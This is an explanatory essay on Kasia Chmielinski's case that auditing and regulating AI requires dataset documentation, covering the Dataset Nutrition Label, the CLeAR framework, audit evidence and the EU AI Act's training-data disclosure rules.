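# Kasia Chmielinski's argument that accountable AI depends on data transparency

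## What does Kasia Chmielinski argue about data and AI?

Kasia Chmielinski is an American technologist who argues that nobody can properly audit, correct or regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system without knowing what data went into it. Chmielinski, who uses the pronoun "they", has built software for about twenty years. The Rockefeller Foundation's profile *Kasia Chmielinski* says they worked on local versions of Google products in Europe, credit models at ZestAI, and farmworker visas and opioid overdose data at the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit. They also advise the United Nations on data and AI. In 2018 they co-founded the Data Nutrition Project, a small nonprofit that designs "nutrition labels" for datasets, and most of their public argument comes from that work.

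Chmielinski's argument starts from how engineers build AI systems. For most current systems, they collect examples, such as past loan applications marked with who repaid, and run a procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples, instead of writing the rules by hand. Those examples are the training data, and the model has little chance to learn whatever they leave out. In *Why AI needs a "nutrition label"* (2024), a TED talk, Chmielinski imagines a diabetes risk score built from the records of adults in one region. It works well for those adults, badly for adults elsewhere and perhaps not at all for children.

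Dataset documentation is a written record of where a dataset came from, what it contains, how people processed it, and what others should and should not use it for. The data file seldom holds this information. A column of ages can look complete even if someone replaced a third of the entries with an average. In *AI ethics advice from former White House technologist*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Product Experience, Chmielinski said that this background matters almost more than the statistics, which a data scientist can run quickly. Chmielinski wanted to know how much data was missing, how someone had filled the gaps and cleaned the rest, and who had paid for the work.

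### The Dataset Nutrition Label

The Dataset Nutrition Label is the project's standard form of such documentation. It came out of Assembly, a fellowship at Harvard and MIT that gave its members four months to work on the ethics and governance of AI. News stories at the time focused on systems that had discriminated against people after being put into use. Chmielinski and their colleagues thought most of these problems came from problems in the training data, which the stories ignored. Chmielinski said on the podcast that someone then turned over a box of cookies, saw the nutrition label, and asked why datasets had nothing like it.

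In *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, which Chmielinski co-wrote, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) supported the idea with an online survey of people who work with data. Forty-seven per cent said they did some analysis of a dataset before building a model on it, and 74 per cent said their organisation had no explicit best practices for doing so. The researchers acknowledge that the survey was small and leaned towards Americans and Europeans in private companies, so the figures suggest a gap in practice but don't measure it well.

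The prototype label covered a single table of payments that drug and device companies made to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015, which the newsroom ProPublica had compiled from US government data. It had seven modules. Three described the file, its origin and its columns in words. The other four were statistical: summary figures, charts of any two columns against each other, a model that generated synthetic data for drugs with few records, and a comparison with the 2010 census. The census comparison was included because a harmless-looking column can stand in for a sensitive one. Zip codes often track race, so a model trained without race data can still sort people by race. In the prototype, payments had a slight positive correlation with white zip codes and a slight negative one with rural zip codes. Holland and colleagues warned that a label may not prompt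 the right questions, and that the census or any other benchmark can contain errors.

Data scientists who commented on the prototype told the team that they came with a specific question, rather than to browse datasets in general, and wanted to know what could go wrong when using the data to answer it. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022), written in 2020, describes the redesign that followed. The user picks a use case and then a type of prediction, and the label shows the known problems relevant to those choices, colour-coded by whether there is a known remedy. Two other panes give an overview and a longer written history of the dataset.

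Chmielinski's Consumer Reports article *The Data Nutrition Project*, from around 2021, gives a worked example using New York City housing data. Someone might use the data to predict how many rent-stabilised flats the city has. The data's label includes a note that some of the existing counts are estimates, with instructions for finding and removing those entries.

The redesign replaced the statistical modules, for the time being, with written answers about how the data came about. Its authors took many of the questions from Datasheets for Datasets, a documentation scheme by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The redesign made the label more useful to someone with a definite purpose, but also more dependent on foresight, because it can only carry alerts about uses that somebody has thought of. Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that harms from unlisted uses could go unnoticed, and that an owner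 might use a label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known faults. A third version, which The Data Nutrition Project dates to 2022, added entries on the subpopulations in a dataset and on any ethical or technical reviews.

In both early rounds, the people who made the labels could see the data. Holland and colleagues raised the possibility that a label could stand in for a dataset its owner refuses to release, and called this "intriguing, even if distant". They added that the owner would probably have to write such a label, and outsiders would then have little to check it against. Chmielinski's later demands on companies depend heavily on the possibility that a label can stand in for unreleased data.

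### The 2024 TED talk

Chmielinski gave the TED talk in New York on 23 May 2024 (date from The Rockefeller Foundation's *Meet the Speakers for TED Salon Big Bets*), and TED released it on 13 June. In the VoiceTube transcript, the talk opens with an offer of lunch from a café whose delicious sandwiches sometimes make people very ill. The café will not disclose its ingredients or recipe, so customers cannot judge the risk and the authorities cannot fix the problem. Chmielinski says the same is true of AI systems, which do a lot of good but harm some groups of people more than others, often along lines of race or gender, and whose ingredients outsiders cannot see.

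Chmielinski acknowledges that the comparison with food is imperfect. People can walk past a suspicious café, but they cannot avoid AI in the same way, and often do not know that an algorithm is handling their bank application or passport check. A shopper can read a food label and put the packet down, whereas someone whose bank has bought a credit model has no such choice. If dataset labels protect that person, they do so through someone else, such as an engineer who picks a better dataset or a regulator who intervenes.

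Chmielinski then describes the "Wild West of data". No global standard exists for judging the quality of a dataset, and few rules govern what data people may use or how. Developers also combine material they have scraped from the web, generated themselves or obtained elsewhere, and they lose information about quality with each merge. Suppose one clinic leaves a blank where it did not ask about smoking, and another leaves a blank for "no". Once the tables are merged, nobody can tell the blanks apart. The people who build the model usually didn't find the data themselves, so they may not know to ask about such problems.

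Chmielinski's main evidence of the harm to people is a system they built that kept classifying them as a white Eastern European woman. Chmielinski is non-binary and mixed-race and wears a hearing aid. They had learned to build for the middle of the distribution, which in practice meant English speakers in Western countries, and they say it took them an embarrassingly long time to notice that their datasets did not include people like Chmielinski. According to the podcast, this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Chmielinski was helping to fill in missing race and ethnicity fields automatically so that officials could see whether vaccines were reaching people fairly. Such an error, repeated across many records, could hide the inequality that officials were looking for.

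The story illustrates a blind spot well, but it does not involve secrecy, since Chmielinski was the builder and had not thought to ask who was missing. The same is true of an example from a later talk, Amazon's hiring tool, which discriminated against women because of bias in historical résumés. The story supports a demand that builders examine their data before using it. In the first talk, Chmielinski goes on to ask that companies also tell the public about their data. That request needs the further premise that builders left to themselves will not look hard enough, or will not act on what they find.

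Chmielinski argues that AI training data is becoming harder to examine. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained on 300 billion words or parts of words. DBRX, a model released about three years later, was trained on eight trillion, according to the talk. Even when a dataset of this size is open, it is too large for anyone to read without tools. Over the same period, developers became less open about their datasets. Private companies also came to build most of the notable models, whereas universities and governments had once produced work that outsiders could examine more easily.

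From here Chmielinski draws three principles for companies:

1. Companies that gather data should say what they are gathering. People could then ask whether it includes copyrighted or private material, and ask the company to stop.
2. They should say what they will do with the data before they do it. A company would need to have a plan, and would probably collect less.
3. Companies that build AI should say what data they used to train it. Chmielinski expects that most will never release the data itself, so labels would have to serve instead.

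The second principle suits a hospital or a lender better than it suits the makers of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then do many different tasks. A company could truthfully announce "We will train a general model" as its plan without telling anyone much. The third principle requires less than it may seem to. It requires only a description, whose quality depends on the honesty and care of whoever writes it.

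In the talk, Chmielinski gave two reasons for labeling a dataset, legal requirement and custom. Packaged food carries nutrition labels because the law requires them. Chmielinski said that AI had hardly any such law, though they welcomed the European Union's AI Act, which had passed that week, as a first step. Custom is why many restaurants mark gluten on their menus without any legal duty, since customers have come to expect it. Chmielinski saw the start of a similar habit among people who build and use datasets. They also admitted that the project's work "only goes so far", since it is very hard to get a label onto every dataset.

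The gluten example depends on law more than it first appears to. Chmielinski says that a restaurant claiming its food is gluten-free had better be right, but dataset labels had no comparable legal backing. On the podcast, Chmielinski described the project as a tool for practitioners who already want to do the right thing, and said that it was not a certification body and did not validate everything on a label. The project's website, however, offered to build "certified" labels for owners of proprietary data.

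### Earlier and later statements

The core of the argument has changed little. The Consumer Reports article already contains the complaint that people look at the output of AI systems when many of the faults enter with the training data, and its phrase "digital free for all" makes the same point as the later Wild West comparison. Chmielinski has also consistently claimed that labelling improves the data itself. On the podcast, Chmielinski described a doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, who builds archives of skin images and works with the project. The label's questions made her realise that she should have made some decisions differently, and she changed them for the next release. Chmielinski called this an unexpected effect, although the 2018 paper had predicted it. This is one collaborator's report, but the mechanism is plausible and would work even if no outsider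 read the label.

The first label was for data scientists, but by 2023 Chmielinski was also addressing governments. In an interview of 3 November that year, Stanford PACS's *Kasia Chmielinski* (2023), they complained that policymakers were "still not talking about data" and that no one knew what ChatGPT had learned from. They suggested asking ChatGPT a question in a language outside the major European ones and watching the quality drop. The test reveals a gap in the training data without any disclosure, but not why the gap is there or what else is missing.

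In the same interview, Chmielinski objected to the attention given to existential risk, the idea that advanced AI could end humanity. They compared it to the film *The Terminator* and contrasted it with "the real problems that we're all confronting right now", meaning systems that already discriminate. Chmielinski was arguing about priorities and gave no argument about how likely a catastrophe is. The case for data transparency does not depend on that likelihood, so a reader who takes extinction seriously could accept all three principles.

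Chmielinski also pointed out in the interview that nobody can test a system for bias without demographic data, and hoped to write guidelines that would weigh this need against privacy. The need for such data is in tension with the second principle, which Chmielinski recommends partly because companies would collect less data. Chmielinski was also gathering examples of "zombie datasets", harmful datasets that people continue to use. One is the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a staple of data science courses, whose users often do not realise that the numbers describe women's bodies. Students can already open the file but lack its context, so this example makes a stronger case for documentation than for access.

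By the end of 2024, Chmielinski was speaking to product managers, and the argument had become more practical. They urged companies that buy AI to ask vendors what data they used for training, what they measure accuracy against, how they will monitor the system and when they would retire it, and to write the answers into the contract. They also recommended evaluations, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and splitting a large system into parts that engineers can test one by one. In the TED talk, Chmielinski had said that without the ingredients we cannot address the problems. On the podcast, they treated data as one of several places to look, which is easier to defend because a test can expose a fault even when nobody knows its origin.

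A later talk for the Open Source Initiative, *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, presents the CLeAR framework, a set of documentation principles that Chmielinski and twelve co-authors published in 2024. Chmielinski repeats the mystery sandwich example and the advice to write documentation while building a system, not afterwards. Chmielinski also applies the principles to the Dataset Nutrition Label and finds faults in it. Its standard layout can lose details that matter in a particular field, and the label is not attached to the dataset, so someone who downloads the data may never see it.

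Chmielinski hardly mentions datasets in one early statement, a short text reproduced in LibreTexts' *Kasia Chmielinski*. In it, they compare an algorithm's decision with a judge's. People have a right to appeal a judge's decision because they accept that judges make mistakes. Chmielinski wanted the same right to appeal an algorithm's decision, because people build algorithms.

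## How would dataset documentation make audits, redress and regulation possible?

Chmielinski and twelve co-authors published the fullest version of the argument, *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, in May 2024. The co-authors worked at universities, nonprofits, IBM, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for download. Many had designed their own documentation schemes. The paper covers datasets, models and whole AI systems. Its two central claims are that documentation "should be mandatory in the creation, usage, and sale" of all three, and that it is "necessary but not sufficient for accountability".

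### From documentation to accountability

The claim that accountable AI needs dataset documentation rests on four uses. Auditors can use the documentation to choose their tests, and investigators can use it to see who made which decision. People harmed by an AI system can base an appeal on it, and regulators can compare it with what a company did.

Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to choose which ones to test. Chmielinski and their co-authors note that machine learning models tend to fail silently, producing normal-looking results even on data very unlike their training data. An auditor who has a record of the training data can see where such failures are likely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system trained on data from an unrepresentative group of people. An auditor who knows this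 can test for the biases the system probably picked up.

A record of decisions covers why someone collected the data, how they cleaned it and which communities they consulted. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that nobody can work this out from the finished system. People who try to reconstruct it later make mistakes. With a record made at the time, an investigator can tell whether an error came from the data supplier, the company that built the model or the organisation that used it.

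Chmielinski had earlier called for a right to appeal an algorithm's decision. The CLeAR paper adds that documentation can supply information for such appeals, above all in health care, child welfare, immigration, lending and public benefits. The paper also states that transparency "provides legal recourse when people are harmed", which is an overstatement because a record is only evidence. The injured person still has to obtain it, and a court or agency needs the power to order a remedy.

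Documentation gives regulators something to inspect. Chmielinski and their co-authors suggest that if it is missing or misleading, or reveals a fault, the system's power to decide without human review should be limited, or the system taken offline, until the problem is fixed.

Redress and regulation also make honest documentation riskier for whoever writes it. A company that admits its data includes few children gives evidence to any parent who later sues. The CLeAR Documentation Framework lists how to reduce the financial and legal risks of disclosing shortcomings among its open questions. These risks are a good reason to make documentation compulsory and penalise omissions, since under a voluntary system the most candid company takes the most risk. Another reason, from Winecoff and Bogen, is that organisations seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it.

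The proposed duty is very broad, however, as *The CLeAR Documentation Framework* recommends documenting datasets and systems of every size because small ones can do harm too. It also advises practitioners to be realistic about resources, and warns that old systems made up of many models can be exceptionally hard to document afterwards. Legislators would have to decide how much documentation to require, and from whom. In Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, the researcher Yacine Jernite proposes a smaller minimum for every AI system: a list of the datasets used, with their sizes and purposes, and a list of the sources of the data and the conditions under which developers obtained it. This minimum would be much easier to require by law, but it might not reveal that a medical dataset includes no data on children.

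### A worked example

Chmielinski's diabetes example from the TED talk shows how the reasoning works. The numbers here are illustrative. A company trains a model on the records of 10,000 adults from one region to flag patients likely to develop diabetes. A clinic elsewhere uses it on 1,000 patients, 30 per cent of whom are children. Some years later, the results are as follows.

| Patients | Developed diabetes | Flagged by the model | Missed | Share flagged |
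|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 adults | 70 | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| 300 children | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All 1,000 | 90 | 71 | 19 | 79% |

An auditor who sees only the outputs can calculate the overall figure of 79 per cent and, if they think to separate the patients by age, find the gap between 90 and 40 per cent. The gap is serious enough to make the clinic stop using the model on children, but the outputs do not show what caused it. The training data may have had no children in it, or it may have had children with wrong diagnoses. The clinic may be entering children's weights in the wrong unit. Each fault has a different remedy, and a different person is responsible for it.

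Suppose the dataset has a label that lists the age range (18 and over) and the region. The absence of children gives the auditor a likely cause, which the company can test by adding children's records and retraining, although representative data does not guarantee an unbiased model. The region entry suggests testing adults by region too, because the 90 per cent for adults may hide worse results for some of them. The clinic could also have used the label before any child was harmed, by checking that the data included no children, who make up 30 per cent of its patients.

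Responsibility depends on who had this information. The clinic is at fault if it ignored a warning against using the model on children. The company is at fault if it knew the age range and still sold the model as suitable for all patients. If the people who assembled the dataset left out the age range, the fault starts with them. A parent seeking compensation would know whom to pursue, and a regulator could compare the label with the company's sales material.

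But nobody could have calculated the 40 per cent from the label. Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that developers can build very different models from the same training data, depending on the design and settings they choose. These models may differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor must at least be able to query the finished model.

Real medical imaging datasets have a similar problem. Cincinnati Children's' *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026) reports that researchers analysed more than 200 public imaging datasets and found that children accounted for just over 1 per cent of the images with age information (6,026 of 512,608). AuntMinnie's *Children 'almost invisible' in public imaging datasets* describes a case study on enlarged hearts, in which models trained on adults raised the most false alarms in children under two. The false-alarm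 rate fell steadily with age, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in image contrast. As in the invented clinic, the researchers needed both the ages in the data and a test of the models to show the problem.

### The four CLeAR principles

CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Chmielinski and their co-authors acknowledge that these principles conflict with each other and with other aims.

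Comparable documentation follows a standard format, so that a user can set two datasets side by side. This conflicts mainly with customisation, because a standard form may leave out entries that only some datasets need, such as dialect for speech. The authors propose a common core, which for datasets includes intended use, source and licence, with further entries that vary by field.

Legible documentation is clear to its intended readers, but making it legible conflicts with making it detailed. Meta's System Cards explain the Instagram feed to the public but omit the technical information an engineer would need. Datasheets for Datasets has so many questions that a lay reader may give up. Chmielinski and co-authors suggest separate versions for different audiences.

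Too little detail can mislead experts as well. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a collection that covers four countries and four languages and has exemplary overall documentation. But labels in the Kenyan part had an agreement score of only 0.13, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Someone reading the general description would have had no reason to suspect this.

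Actionable documentation is detailed enough for readers to decide, for example, whether to use a dataset or how to audit a model. That detail may expose private data or trade secrets. The CLeAR Documentation Framework accepts that owners should be able to redact personal information, protected intellectual property and any "essential information or design elements" whose release would make them less competitive, and it leaves the limits to regulation. This is a large concession, because a company could describe the source of its data, or the way it filtered the data, as essential to its competitiveness, and an auditor may need exactly that information.

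Redaction is sometimes clearly right. The Sovereign Bodies Institute keeps a database of missing and murdered Indigenous people. Out of respect for their families, it publishes only a list of the data fields, and anyone who wants more has to apply. Casper and colleagues recommend similar controlled access for commercial secrets. Auditors could work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. That would help an auditor or a regulator, but an injured person would still see only the redacted version.

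Keeping documentation robust and up to date takes time and money. Hugging Face found in its research that the most useful parts of a model's documentation, on bias, risks and limitations, were also the hardest and slowest to write.

In a talk for the Open Source Initiative, Chmielinski applied the principles to three documents, including the project's own label.

| Principle | Hugging Face data card | Google Gemini model card | Dataset Nutrition Label |
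|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Standard format on the site, but voluntary | Standard for Google's models, but the PDF format hinders comparison | Standard layout, but can lose details specific to a field |
| Legible | Little information, for technical readers | Clear to ethics and safety specialists | Clear to general practitioners and researchers |
| Actionable | Licence and citation, but no guidance on use | Helps people plan safety tests, less useful to practitioners | Clear guidance on uses and limitations |
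| Robust | Attached to the dataset, but no update date or contact | Has dates and contacts, but each update needs a new PDF | Has dates and contacts, but separate from the dataset |

The label gets the highest rating for guidance to users, but its own designer gave that rating. If the Hugging Face card is as Chmielinski describes it, the auditor in the diabetes example could use it to check the licence and little else. The Gemini card documents a model, so its purpose differs from that of the other two.

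None of these ratings measures whether the documents are true. The CLeAR framework mentions accuracy in its explanation of legibility but does not make it a separate principle. A false statement in a standard format, with a date and a contact address, could score well on all four. This is a significant gap for a regulator, who has to rely on the content.

### Is documentation a precondition?

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of a commercial AI system, tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified people as male or female from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru did the audit without documentation of the training data, which the companies' descriptions did not mention. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

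Overall, the services classified between 87.9 and 93.7 per cent of the faces correctly, but their error rates were 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The researchers then looked at the South African photographs alone, which were of consistent quality. All the mistakes Microsoft's service made in this group were on darker-skinned women, so poor photographs could not fully explain the gap.

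People can therefore detect a harm without knowing anything about the training data, but they need to know about the test data. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6 and 86.2 per cent of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin, so they had to build and label their own.

The harm was harder to explain. Buolamwini and Gebru could only suggest that darker skin might go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were less common in the companies' training data. The companies could go further because they had the data. By August 2018 all three had released new versions, which cut error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, without publishing a record of their data. Bad publicity may have mattered more than documentation, since Amazon's service, which the original study had not covered, still misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned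 women that month.

Outsiders could measure the improvement but could not see how the companies had achieved it. The method matters because fixing one problem can cause a new harm. IBM, for example, built a more diverse facial recognition dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose users had no chance to consent to that use.

People can also learn what a dataset contains without documentation, by examining the data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets this way. But this works only if they can get the data, and the files seldom show who decided to include something or why.

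The word "precondition" is thus too strong for detecting harm, and for repairs by a developer who already knows the data. It fits better when outsiders want to explain a harm or assign responsibility, but even then a dataset label may be the wrong document. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, Facebook's engineers gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The fault was in the ranking formula, and no description of the training data would have revealed it. The CLeAR framework can handle such cases because it covers models and systems as well as datasets.

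At a February 2024 briefing, Jernite said that methods for evaluating models were not mature enough to guarantee trustworthy results, which is a reason not to rely on testing instead of data documentation. *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024) summarises the briefing for NAIAC, a US government advisory committee. Hugging Face's text of the remarks also mentions the problem of contamination. If test questions also appear in the training data, a model can answer correctly from memory, and an auditor who knows nothing about the data may mistake this for ability.

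The objection that audit methods are immature will weaken as the methods improve. Contamination is a more lasting objection, because even an excellent test is unreliable if the model has already learned the answers. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new questions, as long as they stay secret. Casper and colleagues add that results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying fault.

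### Where nobody recorded race, sex or age

Even with good documentation, some audits fail for lack of data. Practitioners support Chmielinski's point that nobody can test for bias without demographic data. In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) report that people who work on fairness in industry often cannot get the demographic data they feel they need. Hua, Heller and colleagues met the same obstacle in their medical imaging study, *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?* They found that a third of public datasets did not report patients' ages, so nobody could use them to compare results by age group.

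Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers in the city who use automated hiring tools to have a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Auditors may not use guesses about a person's race or sex. As Cen and Alur explain, applicants who did not report these details are left out of the analysis, even if the hiring tool itself infers them. An employer that never asked for these details may have too few usable records for a meaningful result.

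A label can warn an auditor that a dataset is missing data, so the auditor can look for a separate test set or build one, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Chmielinski worked on labels for commonly used race and ethnicity datasets during a 2023–24 fellowship, according to Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity. The CLeAR framework allows redactions for privacy, but these need care. A hospital can remove patients' birth dates and still publish how many were under 18, but removing the age groups too would prevent an audit by age.

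### Do people make better datasets when they have to document them?

In the Open Source Initiative talk, Chmielinski claimed that teams who know they must document their work "make better choices throughout the process". Gebru and colleagues made this argument before the CLeAR framework existed, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They wrote that the main purpose of documentation for dataset creators was to make them reflect on their work and give them a chance to change it, and they opposed automating documentation for this reason.

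Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings, and found limited evidence directly linking documentation to better governance. Most of the frameworks had not been tested with practitioners. The review classes the first two papers on the Dataset Nutrition Label as feasibility analyses, meaning they showed that the label could be filled in. It lists no evaluation of the CLeAR framework.

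One experiment in the review partly supports the claim. Practitioners who received documentation with a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn their concerns into a plan of action. However, the experiment involved reading documentation, while Chmielinski's claim is about writing it. The review also cites research in which writing documentation helped teams think through how to label attributes such as gender, and a study of Wikipedia communities in which documenting a model together led to better-informed decisions about its design. These cases, along with the doctor at Memorial Sloan Kettering who changed her skin-image archive, suggest that the effect is real in groups that take the exercise seriously.

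Some groups document their datasets without reflecting on their choices. Winecoff and Bogen found that practitioners under time pressure copied text from the documentation of other systems or left questions blank, and that employers gave them little credit for doing the work well. While designing templates for Hugging Face, McMillan-Major and colleagues (2021) identified a subtler danger, described in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, that people may write down a known harm as a way of justifying it and then do nothing about it. A legal duty to document datasets would produce more documentation, but many of the people it brought in would write only to comply, and they are the least likely to reflect on their choices. To find out whether the duty improves datasets, researchers would have to compare the work of similar teams with and without it.

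## How much have developers disclosed voluntarily, and how much under the EU AI Act?

Developers of large AI models have voluntarily disclosed very little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of a yearly comparison run from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about their training data and the computing power they used for training.

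Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added questions on how companies acquire data and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies also tended to score badly in 2023 and 2024, before these changes, on questions about copyright, licences and personal information in their data.

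Companies that disclose voluntarily can stop. Among the six companies in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 Labs and Anthropic rose to the top. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4. Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its earlier public promises.

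The documents that do exist are hard to compare. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and found large differences in scope and structure. They then collected 100 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face, and counted 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, information about training under 38, and information about licences under eight. The CLeAR framework's call for comparable documentation is meant to solve this problem.

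The researchers also rated how fully each card covered 11 topics. More than 90 per cent of the cards included some information on the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. Only about 60 per cent covered bias and fairness, often superficially, and about the same share listed unsuitable uses for the model.

Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search public documents on 50 models and vote on how complete the documents were. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. These scores are a poor measure of data disclosure, because safety evaluations and critical risks account for 45 of the 100 points and everything to do with data for only 15, so a company could score 80 without describing its training data at all.

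### Who must tell what to whom

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Kaminski and Selbst (2026) explain that the Act is essentially a product safety law that sorts AI systems into tiers by risk. Legislators added the provisions on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, later in the drafting, and they depart from this scheme. The Act therefore has one set of data rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models.

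Article 10 of the EU AI Act regulates the data used to develop high-risk systems, which are those used where errors can seriously affect people, as in hiring or credit. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must look for likely biases and gaps in their data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, as complete and free of errors as possible, and suited to the places and people the system is meant for. The maker of Chmielinski's imagined diabetes model would have to consider whether data on adults from one region could represent all its intended patients.

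Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation, and Annex IV lists its contents, including where the datasets came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. The annex uses the word "datasheets", the name of Gebru and colleagues' documentation scheme.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare separate documents for the authorities and for companies that want to build on the model. Article 53(1)(d) also requires them to publish a summary of the training content. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text in *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*.

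| Duty | What it covers | Who sees the document |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Quality and governance of data for high-risk systems | No separate document; the provider records the work under Article 11 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation of high-risk systems, including their datasets | National authorities and any outside body that certifies the system |
| Article 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation of general-purpose models, including training and testing | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
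| Article 53(1)(b) | Information for companies building on a general-purpose model | Those companies |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Summary of the content used for training | Everyone |

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 53, officials must keep the documentation they obtain confidential, including any trade secrets. Casper and colleagues recommend similar controlled access for auditors, but here officials get it instead. Journalists, researchers and rejected job applicants have no right to the fuller documents.

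### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A lender's credit model therefore does not have to meet Articles 10 and 11 until more than three years after the Act entered into force.

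In its Omnibus proposal, the Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards. It also proposed letting somewhat larger companies use the simpler technical documentation already allowed for small firms.

The Omnibus also bears on Chmielinski's point that nobody can test for bias without demographic data. The original Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and under strict conditions. The European Commission proposed a broader permission, with safeguards, for both providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems). The adopted law may be narrower than this proposal. A broader permission would help a bank compare its error rates by ethnic group, but would not require the bank to do so or to publish the result.

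### The template for the public summary

The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models on schedule. On 24 July 2025 the AI Office published the template that providers must use for the public summary. The law firm WilmerHale describes it in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. It has three parts:

1. General information: the model and its provider, the types of content (text, images, video or audio), the approximate size of the training data, and the languages and demographic groups it covers.
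2. Data sources: large datasets by name, any licensed content, user data and AI-generated data, and details of web scraping. The provider must say how its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, operated and when they ran. It must also list the top 10 per cent of the domain names it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains.
3. Data processing: how the provider respected copyright holders who had opted out, and how it removed illegal content.

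Providers of open-source models must also publish a summary. Anyone who keeps training a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if there is a material change.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date. Older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

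The domain list is the most specific item in the template, but the Commission left unclear how providers should calculate it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, points out that providers could rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, and that nobody knew how to measure the size of the content. Video files are far larger than text, so if a provider ranked all sites together by file size, video platforms could push newspapers and forums off the list. Bertuzzi warns that the vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

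Chmielinski commented on the Act before the template existed. In the 2024 TED talk, which VoiceTube transcribes, they noted that the Act had no requirements "around making the training data available" but did have provisions for transparency labelling, which they called "a really good first step". They mentioned the Dataset Nutrition Label and datasheets as examples of such labels.

The first part of that verdict has held up, since no provider has to release its data. The second part is too favorable as far as the public is concerned. The documentation required by Annex IV is the closest thing in the Act to a dataset label, but only authorities and certifiers will see it. The public summary is more like a list of data sources, and copyright and data protection shaped its template more than fairness did. The summary's entry on languages and demographic groups could help someone looking for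 gaps, but its main fields omit the guidance on suitable and unsuitable uses that makes Chmielinski's label helpful to practitioners.

### Industry's objections

Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (June 2024) predicted that the EU AI Act would expose one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Companies and their trade associations lobbied for a less detailed template, arguing that the details were trade secrets, that publishing them could create security risks and that compliance would cost too much.

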